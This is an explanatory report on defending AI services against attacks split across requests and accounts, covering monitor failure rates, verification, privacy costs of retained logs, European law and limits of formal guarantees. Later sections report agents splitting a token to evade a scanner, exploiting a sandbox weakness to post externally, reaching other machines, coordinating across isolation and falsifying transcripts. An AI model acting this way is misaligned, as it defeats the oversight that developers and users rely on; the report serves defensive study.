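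Five of the practical monitors' eight scoring methods ranked a request for one of the functions above an unrelated request 97% to 99% of the time. But across 1,381 monitor settings, the median monitor blocked attack requests only about 3% more often than matched harmless ones. When matched harmless requests were plentiful and the attacker could try a second time, every monitor within the limits let all the attacks through.

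### How far to trust the results

The monitors that were told the exact functions provide the strongest evidence, because their failures can't come from misreading a request. The practical monitors had several limitations. Four relied on a small 2-billion-parameter model that read only the first 400 characters of each request. The matched harmless requests began with a long background passage, so these monitors almost never reached the request itself. A fifth, the published monitor TwinGate, read less than 5% of a typical request.

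The researchers had also adapted other teams' monitors to judge only the requests, although some of the originals use the model's answers or tool-call results as well. Many of the alarm thresholds transferred badly to the unfamiliar tasks. One monitor blocked 0.6% of matched harmless requests on the main test tasks but 65% on the unfamiliar ones. Even when the researchers chose each threshold with hindsight, the lowest attack success rate within the 1% limit was still 96%. Versions that read the whole request might do better, but none can beat the theoretical limit when its premises hold.

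The test assumes those premises. The researchers chose at random which of the matching requests was the attacker's, so the test can't show how often real attackers look exactly like harmless users. Public data doesn't show who combines answers outside a service. The tasks also come only from programming, where many people have harmless uses for the same function. A piece of a biological weapon might have far fewer harmless uses, which would make *D* smaller and the attack easier to stop.

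### Why another test found larger gains

Brown and colleagues' monitor caught about a fifth more attacks by combining evidence across accounts, without causing more false blocks. Sun and colleagues adapted that monitor, but their version blocked nothing at the threshold they selected.

The harmless traffic probably explains much of the difference. Most of the coding and web browsing in Brown and colleagues' test was unrelated to the hacking exercises, so a cluster of requests that resembled hacking was good evidence of an attack. In Sun and colleagues' test, such a cluster also contained harmless requests for the same functions.

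The adapted monitor's scores fit this explanation. The monitor ranked requests for the pieces above unrelated requests 97% of the time. After the researchers removed the background passage from the matched requests, it couldn't tell those requests from attack requests at all, but by then it was giving nearly every request the same score.

Sun and colleagues also set a stricter limit on false blocks, allowing at most 0.5% for unrelated traffic. Brown and colleagues' monitor blocked 1.47% of harmless conversations.

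The results are therefore compatible, and which one a service should expect depends on its own traffic. When Sun and colleagues included only one matched harmless request for each attack request, the best monitor within the limits held attackers' success rate to 40% on the first attempt, but the rate rose to 84% with five attempts. Watching several accounts together can help a service whose customers rarely ask for the dangerous pieces, but it will help much less if the customers include thousands of security engineers, unless the service knows who they are.

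### Finding the accounts that belong together

Real attackers often leave evidence that links their accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. It reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. In other cases, Anthropic identified the company behind the requests from their technical details and network addresses.

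These campaigns were easier to detect than a decomposition attack would be. They averaged about 670 exchanges per account, with many variations on the same prompts. In Sun and colleagues' test on unfamiliar tasks, an attack needed only three or four requests on average, leaving few requests to compare. Anthropic also doesn't know how many campaigns it missed.

Banning accounts doesn't end a campaign if new ones are easy to get. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, replaced them as they were banned, and mixed its traffic with unrelated customers' requests. The company has since strengthened checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, the types that fraudsters had exploited most.

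After that report, Anthropic accused Moonshot of using 5,380 fraudulent accounts to pass its own customers' requests to Claude without telling them, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. A monitor that kept state for each of these accounts would have treated unrelated customers as one user.

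### Letting verified users through

A service can also ask harmless users to verify their identity. In the example with *D* = 10, suppose verified users make nine of the ten harmless requests for the piece that harmless users need least often. The monitor can let those nine requests through and block all other requests for that piece. *D* falls from 10 to 1, so an average of one false block per attack is enough to reduce attack success from 90% to zero. This works only if the attacker has no verified account.

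OpenAI runs a scheme of this kind for security work, with three levels of safeguards, described in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Ordinary users get the standard safeguards. Verified defenders get fewer refusals on tasks such as analysing malware or checking that a fix works. A smaller group, subject to stronger verification and tighter account controls, can use a more permissive model to test systems with the owners' permission. The safeguards still block activities such as stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems.

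Verification makes an account more valuable to steal. OpenAI therefore requires individuals who use its most permissive models to have logins that resist phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into revealing a password. According to its help page, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the company may ask applicants about their organisation, the work they want to do and the workspace they will use, and approval isn't automatic.

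The scheme depends on OpenAI being able to tell who is using the model. Botcrawl, a security news site, reported that OpenAI may limit access to its more permissive models when people use them through other companies' platforms, because it knows less there about the user and the purpose. OpenAI can also limit access for customers whose data it doesn't keep.

In its present form, trusted access does little against decomposition. In OpenAI's example, the standard model refuses to write a working attack on a published security flaw, a request that looks risky by itself. The pieces of a decomposed task look like ordinary programming, so any account can ask for them. To stop such an attack, the service would have to withhold some ordinary-looking functions from unverified users.

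That might affect few people. In one of Sun and colleagues' replays, matched requests made up only 0.061% of harmless traffic, so blocking a quarter of them would block about one harmless request in 6,500. Sun and colleagues warn that this way of counting can understate a defence's burden, because all the false blocks fall on people who need those functions. But a service might reasonably accept those blocks to prevent a catastrophic harm if the people affected could get verified within a day or so. It would also need a list of the dangerous combinations and a reliable way to recognise each piece. Verification would reduce privacy, although anonymous credentials could limit the loss.

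### Charging for accounts and limiting retries

Charging for each new account discourages large campaigns much more than small ones. At $50 each, 24,000 accounts would cost $1.2 million. An attacker who splits a task into seven pieces and uses one account for each would pay $350. A charge high enough to deter the smaller attack would also turn away many ordinary customers.

A charge deters attackers only if they pay it themselves. *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul about a CNBC report, lists stolen credit cards and hijacked accounts among the ways of getting access. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's work on such threats, says in the article that stopping account fraud completely is very hard but slowing it is worth the effort. Slowing it is a reasonable aim against a company that needs millions of answers before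 its next model is ready, but achieves less against someone who needs seven answers and can wait.

Limits on retries have a similar weakness, because a person who reaches the limit on one account can open another. The service could instead limit attempts at a particular function across all new accounts, but harmless newcomers would use up the same allowance. Even a perfectly enforced limit of one attempt leaves attack success at 80% in the worked example, so the limit has to supplement another defence.

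### Attaching the limit to what needs protecting

When every identity must draw on the same resource, the service can add up use of that resource without knowing who is asking. Suppose a hospital gives each researcher a privacy budget of ε = 1. Someone with six accounts can pool the answers and learn as much as a budget of 6 allows. If the hospital instead attaches a single budget of 1 to the patient data, the six accounts together can't exceed it. But one busy researcher can then use up everyone's allowance.

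A service can also control where people combine the answers. Sun and colleagues list restricted tools, narrower permissions and isolated computing environments among the possible defences. The hospital could require researchers' agents to work inside its own system and let only approved results leave. The researchers could then combine any answers they like inside that system.

This works for records, payments and programs that must run on the service's own machines, but not for advice or for code that a person can copy and run elsewhere.

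### Pieces from other providers

An attacker can get the pieces from different companies, as Jones and colleagues showed by pairing a strong model with a weak one. In Sun and colleagues' test, the attacker's own model split the tasks and combined the answers, so the service had no record of either step.

Companies can share evidence about suspicious accounts. Anthropic says it passes technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities. In some of the distillation cases, partners who had seen the same activity on their own platforms helped confirm who was responsible. But no company has a record of what a person does with an open-weight model on a private computer.

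If an open model can supply all but one piece of an attack, a guarded service will only receive a request for the missing piece, and to stop the attack it would have to treat that piece as if it were the whole task. If open models can supply every piece, blocking them at one service inconveniences its customers and prevents almost no harm. Tracking a set of pieces across accounts is therefore most useful when at least two of them are available only from guarded models.

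## What tracking users costs in privacy

A service can detect several accounts collecting pieces of one plan only if it keeps records on everyone who asks for such a piece, and nearly all of those people are harmless. How much it learns about them depends on how much history the rule covers.

A session budget needs only a counter, which the service can delete when the session ends. Someone who stole the counter would learn that an agent had spent $3,600, but not on what. A budget for an account over the past month needs a ledger of times and amounts, and a ledger that shows $120 going to the same clinic every Tuesday reveals a good deal about the user. Comparing accounts takes the most data, because the service can't tell in advance which requests will turn out to be related. Liao and colleagues' retrieval defence keeps a bank of past queries, and Brown and colleagues' online monitor keeps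 conversations and their embeddings.

Short passages of text can often be recovered from their embeddings, even though an embedding is only a list of numbers. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) recovered 92% of short passages word for word. They could query the model that had produced the embeddings, and someone who stole the embeddings might be able to do that too. A service that deletes its transcripts but keeps the embeddings therefore protects its users' privacy less than it seems to.

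### How a stored history can hurt people

The most obvious danger is a breach. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open. It held more than a million log entries, some of which contained users' chats. A court can also compel a company to hand over its records.

A company that tracks users to block harmful requests may also use what it learns for other purposes, such as reporting users to law enforcement. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no baseline for judging the number of referrals. Reporting a threat of violence may well be right, but a user who accepted monitoring as a way to block requests might object to its use for reporting.

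Monitoring also produces profiles of lawful people. A novelist who researches poisons and a nurse who asks about overdoses can both end up with records that look suspicious. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a consumer's chat as a violation of its usage policy, the company may keep the chat for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. Anthropic applies the same periods to its business customers. If a classifier wrongly flagged one conversation in a thousand, someone with 20 conversations a month would have a 21% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in a year.

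People who expect to be monitored may stop asking some questions. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped after the June 2013 revelations about American internet surveillance, though reading them remained legal. The study concerns government surveillance, so a company's monitor could have a smaller effect. The company's false-block rate wouldn't show this effect, because it covers only questions that users send.

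### What the developers keep

When other companies' software uses OpenAI's models through its API, OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These logs may contain prompts, answers and data derived from them, such as classifier outputs. OpenAI can keep the logs longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect someone from harm.

In 2025, Google kept prompts and answers from its Gemini API for 55 days to detect abuse. If human reviewers had read a chat from its Gemini app, Google could keep a copy for up to three years, detached from the user's account, even if the user deleted the original.

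Many businesses had agreements under which the developer stored none of their prompts or answers. Anthropic ended this for its most capable models in June 2026. Under its *Covered Models* policy, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from these models for at least 30 days by default, because some misuse can be detected only across many requests. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through.

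Customers objected to the data retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted their use internally. Anthropic had expected this. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) quotes a risk report in which Anthropic called the policy a real risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, but essential for catching attacks that span several requests.

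### What zero retention leaves the monitor

Under an ordinary zero-retention agreement, a monitor can check each request as it arrives but can't go back to it later. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing checks for these customers judged each interaction individually.

A service could still keep numbers computed while it had the text, such as a suspicion score. Willing advises buyers to ask whether "zero retention" covers metadata and safety signals as well as prompts. But without the text, a monitor can't distinguish an attack split into twenty pieces from one awkward question reworded twenty times, since either could produce twenty middling scores on one account.

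Both companies have since built systems that leave the history with the customer. In OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, automated software looks for patterns across a customer's stored interactions, and OpenAI staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert and can share the content in an appeal. OpenAI began rolling the system out in September 2026, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026).

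Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, opened as a public beta in November 2026. The customer still has to keep 30 days of prompts and answers, but in its own cloud storage and under its own encryption keys (Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). Anthropic's software, run by the cloud company, occasionally runs 15-minute scans for signs of sophisticated attacks. If it finds any, it produces a Safety Case, which gives a category of harm and the identifiers of the suspicious transcripts (Abdullahi, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*). The customer's security team reads those transcripts and reports back.

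The developer retains no content, but someone else does. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it keeps some information from earlier. In his view, zero retention shifts the burden of investigating to the customer rather than removing it.

This arrangement works best when a thief has stolen an employee's login, because the customer wants to catch the thief. It works less well when the customer is the attacker, because the people who read the transcripts are the ones under suspicion and the developer has only a category to act on. It also divides the evidence when an attack spans several customers. If an attacker uses stolen logins from two banks and sends half the pieces of a task through each, each bank's history contains only half the attack, which may not look like an attack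 unless the software can combine what it finds in the two stores.

Zero retention has exceptions too. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse, even under a zero-retention agreement. With written notice, it can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for a particular model if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Staff may then read the content that its classifiers flag.

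Axios notes that OpenAI designed Private Safety Processing for business and API customers, not for people on its free or paid ChatGPT plans. Businesses got better privacy terms because they could refuse to buy, and one person with a $20 subscription doesn't have that leverage.

### A court order to stop deleting

A court can order a company to keep records that it promised to delete after 30 days. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and its lawyers wanted evidence of how ChatGPT used its articles. The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves, even though those users weren't parties to the case.

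OpenAI objected, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved. In November, Judge Wang ordered the company to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026. Removing names and addresses helps, but people describe their illnesses, jobs and families in chats, sometimes in enough detail that someone who knows them could recognise them.

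The preservation order didn't affect API customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had none of their logs to preserve. Customer-held storage offers weaker protection. It keeps the records out of a lawsuit against the developer, but a court can still order the customer to produce them.

### European law on keeping logs

Article 5 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, allows a company to keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. The law doesn't set a number of days. Preventing abuse can be a legitimate purpose, so keeping 30 days of transcripts may be lawful, but the company has to be able to show that seven days, or a set of counters, wouldn't be enough. It can use tests of how much harm a longer history catches as evidence.

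Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually demand human review and contest the result. Refusing one request probably isn't significant enough to count, but closing an account that someone needs for work might be. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision when a lender relies on it heavily. A monitor's suspicion score could be treated the same way if it largely determines whether an account is closed.

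These two articles are in tension. Minimising data means deleting transcripts early and letting few people read them, but a fair appeal needs someone to read what the user wrote. If the service has kept only a score, such as 0.83, neither the user nor the reviewer can check whether it was justified.

The EU's AI Act seems to lean more towards keeping records. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation using it to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were postponed in 2026 and now start in December 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for another.

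The conflict is limited because the AI Act requires logs of events, not full transcripts, and its six-month minimum for keeping them gives way where other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The requirement also covers only high-risk systems, which general coding agents usually aren't. An employer whose agent screens applicants could log the time, the tool call, the model version and a reference number, and leave out the applicant's letter. Such a log would do little to help a monitor find attacks spread over several sessions, and the GDPR restricts reusing it for that purpose anyway. The AI Act therefore does little to justify a developer keeping every user's conversations.

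### Keeping less

The service can delete a request and store only what it has worked out from it. The bits that Isak and Dressman's Magnet keeps can still reveal a listed set of pieces months later, but not a combination that nobody had listed when the service deleted the text. The bits are also sensitive, however little space they take up. A user who asked how to disable a burglar alarm would not want an employer to see the bit that records it.

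Expiry keeps every record for a limited time, so an attacker can beat it by waiting. Suppose a task has seven pieces, and the monitor deletes each record after 30 days and raises an alarm when it holds four pieces at once. If the attacker asks for one piece every 11 days, the monitor never holds more than three, and the attack takes 66 days. That delay matters much more to a criminal who has just stolen a password and expects the owner to change it than to someone planning a burglary for next summer.

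A service can also study its traffic in aggregate. *Clio* (Tamkin and colleagues, 2024), a system from Anthropic, uses a model to summarise each conversation without personal details, groups similar summaries by their embeddings, and uses a model to describe each group. It drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, so analysts see descriptions of common activities rather than individual chats. On artificial data with known topics, it recovered the right topic 94% of the time. Anthropic also used it to find a network of automated accounts that produced text to manipulate search results, even though no single conversation clearly broke the rules.

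Clio's minimum group size protects privacy by leaving small groups out of the results, but this also hides the small groups of requests that decomposition produces. Seven requests from seven accounts, for example, would not appear. Clio suits campaigns that use hundreds of accounts, but to act on one, the service has to link the group back to those accounts, which removes some of the privacy protection.

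Staged access limits who can read the history without changing detection. For retained business data on its covered models, Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read the conversations. A small set of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. This works well against curious employees but doesn't protect the data from a court order. If the company's own systems can decrypt the data, an intruder who takes over those systems may be able to decrypt it too.

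### A token that limits use without naming the user

Anonymous credentials let a service limit how much each person does without recording who did it. One of the oldest kinds relies on the blind signature, which David Chaum proposed in the early 1980s.

Suppose the school wants to stop pupils from getting all five parts of an essay from its writing assistant by using several accounts. The school office, which knows every pupil, gives each of them four tokens a week. The assistant asks for one token per part and doesn't ask for a name. The office has a public key, made up of the numbers 33 and 3, and a secret number, 7. All the sums are remainders after division by 33. (Real keys have hundreds of digits, and real tokens include an extra scrambling step that prevents forgery.)

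1. **Choose.** The pupil's computer picks a random serial number for the token, say 5, and a random blinding number, say 2.
2. **Blind.** It sends the office 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7. The office can't tell from this that the serial number is 5.
3. **Sign.** The office checks who the pupil is and that she has had fewer than four tokens this week. It raises 7 to its secret power, 7⁷, and returns the remainder, 28.
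4. **Unblind.** The computer divides 28 by the blinding number and gets 14, which is the office's signature on 5.
5. **Spend.** The pupil gives the assistant the pair (5, 14). The assistant computes 14³, which leaves 5, so it knows that the office signed the token.
6. **Record.** The assistant adds 5 to a list of spent tokens and refuses it next time.

The blinding cancels out because the office's secret power undoes the public one. Raising 5 × 2³ to the power 7 gives 5⁷ × 2, and dividing by 2 leaves 5⁷, the signature the office would have put on 5 directly. The office never saw 5 or 14. It saw only the blinded number, 7, and for any token a pupil might spend, some blinding number would have produced that 7. Even if the office and the assistant compare their records, the numbers don't show whose token it was.

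A pupil with five accounts still has only four tokens, so the limit holds for each person without the assistant linking any accounts. This works because the office supplies the information about identity that the assistant lacks, as identity checks do for a monitor. The office can change its key every week so that unused tokens expire.

The tokens limit the number of requests, regardless of what the requests add up to. They stop a pupil who wants help with five different introductions, but not one who gets four parts of an essay this week and the fifth the next. Two pupils can also pool their tokens. A request may reveal its author, for instance if she signs her essay or spends a token seconds after the office issues it.

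If the monitor needs a history and not just a count, each person can have one lasting pseudonym per service, as *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposes. An issuer checks that someone is a real person who hasn't already received a credential, and the person can then prove this to any service without revealing a name. The pseudonym is different for each service, so two services can't match their records by comparing pseudonyms. A monitor could keep state for each pseudonym and detect whatever an account-level monitor detects, with far fewer duplicate accounts. But the accumulated history would still be a profile, and a long enough profile can identify someone without a name.

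### The argument over watching across accounts

The best argument for cross-account monitoring is that it can prevent greater losses of privacy. Abdullahi describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which the attackers divided the work among several AI agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. If such an attack succeeds against a hospital, its patients lose far more privacy than they would if software had scanned the hospital's prompts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that some attackers use stolen business logins, and that this is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for unusual behaviour. Brown and colleagues' tests support the claim that evidence from other accounts catches attacks that single-conversation monitors miss.

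The service watches everyone to find very few people, and the people this tracking is most meant to catch have the strongest reasons to disguise their requests or use another service. The records also remain dangerous for as long as they exist, and the New York Times case showed that the company doesn't fully control how long that is.

Anthropic's conduct is evidence that the need for retention varies between customers. Within weeks of calling 30-day retention essential, it offered eligible customers a temporary exemption for their internal use of Fable 5 and 5.1, while real-time checks continued. Such an exemption is sensible for a large bank whose identity and staff are known, but it would be much riskier for a stranger with a new email address.

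The debate lacks a figure for how many attacks retained data caught that single-request checks missed. Anthropic's announcement describes kinds of attack but doesn't give this figure. A developer could produce it by running the same monitor on the same traffic with 30 days of transcripts, with seven days, and with derived counts only. If the monitor caught nearly as much with seven days as with 30, keeping the other 23 days would be hard to justify under the GDPR or to a customer.

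## What a guarantee over histories assumes

A service that keeps its users' history needs reason to believe that the gate reading that history will prevent harm. Suppose the company with the bill-paying agent has a mathematical proof that its gate enforces a $5,000 budget. To conclude that the agent can't drain the account through small payments, the company needs six premises, and the proof establishes only some of them.

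### The six premises

| Premise | What a proof about software can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every consequential action passes the gate | The agent's program has no other route to the payment service | Whether the agent can break out of that program |
| 2. The recorded history is true and complete | The gate logs each call before running it | Whether the tools report what really happened |
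| 3. The monitor state summarises the history without hiding danger | The state gives the same verdict as the full history would | How often a language model reading the history misses a warning sign |
| 4. The accumulation unit includes everyone who pools results | All the listed accounts share one total | Who is behind the accounts |
| 5. The specification covers the harm | The rules don't contradict each other | Whether an agent can obey every rule and still do harm |
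| 6. A safe course remains after a block | The rules permit some way to finish or undo the task | Whether the agent takes it, and whether it works |

If every action must pass through the gate, the log is accurate, and the monitor's state retains enough of the history to apply the rule, then the gate's verdicts are correct for the rule as written. Obeying that rule prevents the harm only if the rule describes the harm and counts everyone's contribution to it. The gate can also do damage itself by stopping an agent halfway through a task.

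A proof can fully settle only the premise about monitor state, and only for exact rules such as budgets. When a language model judges the history, researchers have to measure how often it misses harm. The company has to assume or investigate who pools the results and which harms the rules leave out.

Huang's telephone company example shows how narrow an exact guarantee is. In 32 recorded test runs, the agent read a record showing that a line's contract had ended, and in 30 of them it restored the line anyway. The benchmark scored 22 of those 30 runs as successes. When Huang replayed the restoration calls through a gate, the gate rejected all 30. With the gate in place, the agent can never restore a line after reading such a record, provided that every restoration goes through the gate and the state the gate checks is still current when the call runs. The replay can't show what the agent would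 have done after a refusal, because the call succeeded in the recording. The system also doesn't check whether the contract had really ended.

Measured premises bring in errors that proofs don't. One of Huang's rules had no violations in 456 runs. But the runs were four attempts at each of 114 tasks, so treating each task as one independent trial, the violation rate could still be as high as 2.6% (with 95% confidence). Such errors add up. If the six premises together rule out the harm, then

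chance of harm ≤ *q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*₆

where *q*ᵢ is the chance that premise *i* fails. Suppose the company can prove the premise about monitor state and is certain that its budget covers every agent it runs, and tests show that each of the other four premises fails at most 2.6% of the time. The chance of harm is then at most 10.4%. Each of the four tests has a 5% chance of giving a wrong bound, so the company can have only 80% confidence in the combined figure.

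The tests also have to match how people will use the system. Failure rates measured with ordinary customers don't apply to attackers, who look for the guarantee's weakest assumption.

### Accidents

A stateful gate works best against accidents, such as an agent that pays a $900 bill, gets no confirmation and keeps paying it. Every payment appears in the log, so a $5,000 budget stops the agent after five payments. The company knows which agents are its own and can make them share one total. The agent isn't trying to get around the gate, although it might still find a way by chance.

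A gate also keeps applying a rule that the model has lost track of, because the gate doesn't depend on the model's memory. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, though training improved this.

The rules may still fail to cover the mistake. In another of Huang's recorded runs, the agent checked a customer's data use twice and found that the customer had used only 8.7 of 15 gigabytes. It told the customer there was plenty left, then sold them a one-gigabyte top-up for $2. No rule prohibited selling a top-up to a customer who didn't need one, and the agent had obeyed every rule about top-ups by checking the customer's use first, looking up the price and staying within the size limit.

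Accidents can also come from changes to the agent. Some agents revise their own memory, instructions and tools between tasks. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which members of an authorised group may use any bank account in the agent's memory. One update adds Bob to the group and another adds an account to the memory. Each update is safe alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

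The researchers tested pairs of such updates without any attacker. They kept only cases in which each update was safe on its own and left the agent able to do its work. Combining the two updates caused unsafe behaviour in 22 of 157 cases on banking tasks from AgentDojo, and in 19 of 1,243 on a broader benchmark. They also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe together although every pair was safe.

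A log of tool calls alone would therefore be an incomplete history for such an agent, because it wouldn't include the updates. Checking every combination of updates soon takes a lot of computation. If memory, instructions and tools each have ten stored items, there are 300 pairs and 1,000 triples across the three parts, and each new item adds 120 combinations. Zhang and colleagues' monitor checks only combinations that the current action brings into use. It cut the rate of unsafe combinations to at most 1.27% on each benchmark, and it ran a safety check on only 20% to 34% of the candidate actions. All these tests used one model, Qwen3-32B, so the rates could be quite different for other agents.

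### Misuse by users

A dishonest user can exceed a cumulative limit without tampering with the gate, the log or the monitor state, by spreading his requests over accounts that the service can't link. Each account's total is then correct and within the limit. A proof that the gate adds up each total correctly doesn't help, because it doesn't establish who controls the accounts.

The user can also look for a harm that the rules leave out. Huang describes a case in which someone misleads an agent using only true facts. For instance, a borrower might give a bank's lending agent three good years of accounts and leave out two bad ones. Every figure is accurate and the agent follows the bank's procedure, but it approves a loan it should have refused. A rule against this would have to cover where the evidence came from and what was missing, and someone at the bank would have to anticipate the deception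 to write it.

Having a language model write more rules doesn't reliably close such gaps. On one benchmark covered by Dantas and colleagues, models kept the intended meaning in only 25% to 34% of their translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language. Newer models may do better, but even a perfect translation would cover only the harms the original text described.

### A misaligned agent

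A misaligned agent pursues something that its developer and user didn't intend, and it may treat the gate as an obstacle. OpenAI's long-running model, the one that split an authentication token to get past a scanner, did this more than once. In an internal test, OpenAI told it to improve the training of a small language model and to post the results only to the company's Slack. Under the public benchmark's instructions, participants were to submit results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to cut it off from outside systems, and then posted the results on GitHub.

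A gate on the model's approved tools couldn't have blocked that post if the model sent it by another route. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries used it.

After pausing access to the model, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and added its monitor for whole sequences of actions. When the monitor pauses a session, it alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. This limits the disruption from false alarms, but it leaves the decision to a user who may be impatient for the result.

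Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed earlier incidents and judged all the actions that the new safeguards missed to be of low severity. In one case, the model connected to its user's other machines without a good reason and tried to reach other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran.

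In July 2026, several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious circumvention. This measurement is encouraging, but it is not a guarantee. The model doesn't always misbehave in the same way when OpenAI replays a situation, so some replays may have given the monitor nothing to catch. The replays also covered only failures that OpenAI already knew about, and a circumvention that escaped the monitor might not appear in OpenAI's later record.

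Even a perfect monitor for one agent can miss what several agents do together. If one agent reads a confidential file and leaves the contents in a shared folder, a second agent can email them to anyone, because its monitor has no record that the first agent read the file.

Developers can't assume that separate agents will stay separate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026, and that many went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, so combining the agents' records would still have left some false entries.

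The accumulation unit must therefore include every agent that could exchange data, whether or not its developer intended the exchange. This increases false blocks. If 200 agents can reach the same folder and one reads a salary file, the gate must require approval for messages from all 200, unless it can track which of them received the data.

A block can also make matters worse if the agent has no acceptable way to stop. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists difficult tasks "without a safe exit" among the causes of the incident, because the agents rarely gave up even when a task appeared impossible. The rules should therefore let an agent report that it has failed, and its training should teach it to use that option.

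### Doubts about formal guarantees

The sharpest published criticism is of guaranteed safe AI, the framework that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes. Its critics mostly accept that people can prove things about programs, but they doubt that such proofs can extend to events in the world.

Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) uses the landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars as an example. Engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but they didn't prove that the rover would land safely. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so removing every bug would leave about 80%.

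The gap is wider for harms that depend on people. To prove that a chatbot's answer won't spread misinformation, developers would have to model everyone who might read it and everything they might do with it. Dickson adds that a true statement can mislead when someone takes it out of context, so even defining the harm is difficult.

Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that the framework only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer researchers to spend that time working out directly which threats they face and why each one would or wouldn't be a problem.

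Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, a model might predict only that a machine's temperature stays below 50 degrees. If that prediction is correct and the machine is safe at every temperature below 50, nobody has to predict the exact temperature. A budget that reserves the most a payment could cost works the same way.

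This kind of caution also rules out some beneficial options. Ammann suggests testing whether any protein in a virus could help it enter a human cell, instead of simulating the whole body. The test would reject dangerous viruses without predicting the course of an illness, but Ammann acknowledges that it would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

Ammann also argues that guarantees over short periods can be enough. A simple, trusted controller stands by while a more capable one runs the system. The verifier checks only that the simple controller could still return the system to safety after the next couple of steps. The simple controller takes over before that becomes impossible. This suits an electricity grid that has a safe operating state to return to. It doesn't help with a confidential email, because no controller can recall the information once someone has read it.

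Dickson describes the framework's supporters as hoping to guarantee failure rates of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé replies that the approach doesn't depend on a zero failure rate, because the safety specification can set an acceptable probability of harm.

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that useful cautious models are feasible "risible" and asks for a demonstration. He also complains that advocates defend the approach's feasibility by limiting it to well-understood areas, then argue for its importance as though it covered AI in general. He adds that monitoring a running system for surprises would be pointless if its developers already had a guarantee.

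The guarantee holds only while the model matches the world, and a monitor can test whether it still does. If the model has temperatures staying below 50 degrees and a sensor reads 60, the operator learns that the guarantee no longer applies. But a monitor can't reveal errors in things it doesn't measure.

The demand for a demonstration is fair, and even Ammann considers the approach unsuitable for building safe chatbots and less suitable for problems that depend on what particular people do. Better candidates include electrical grids and supply chains, which scientists understand well.

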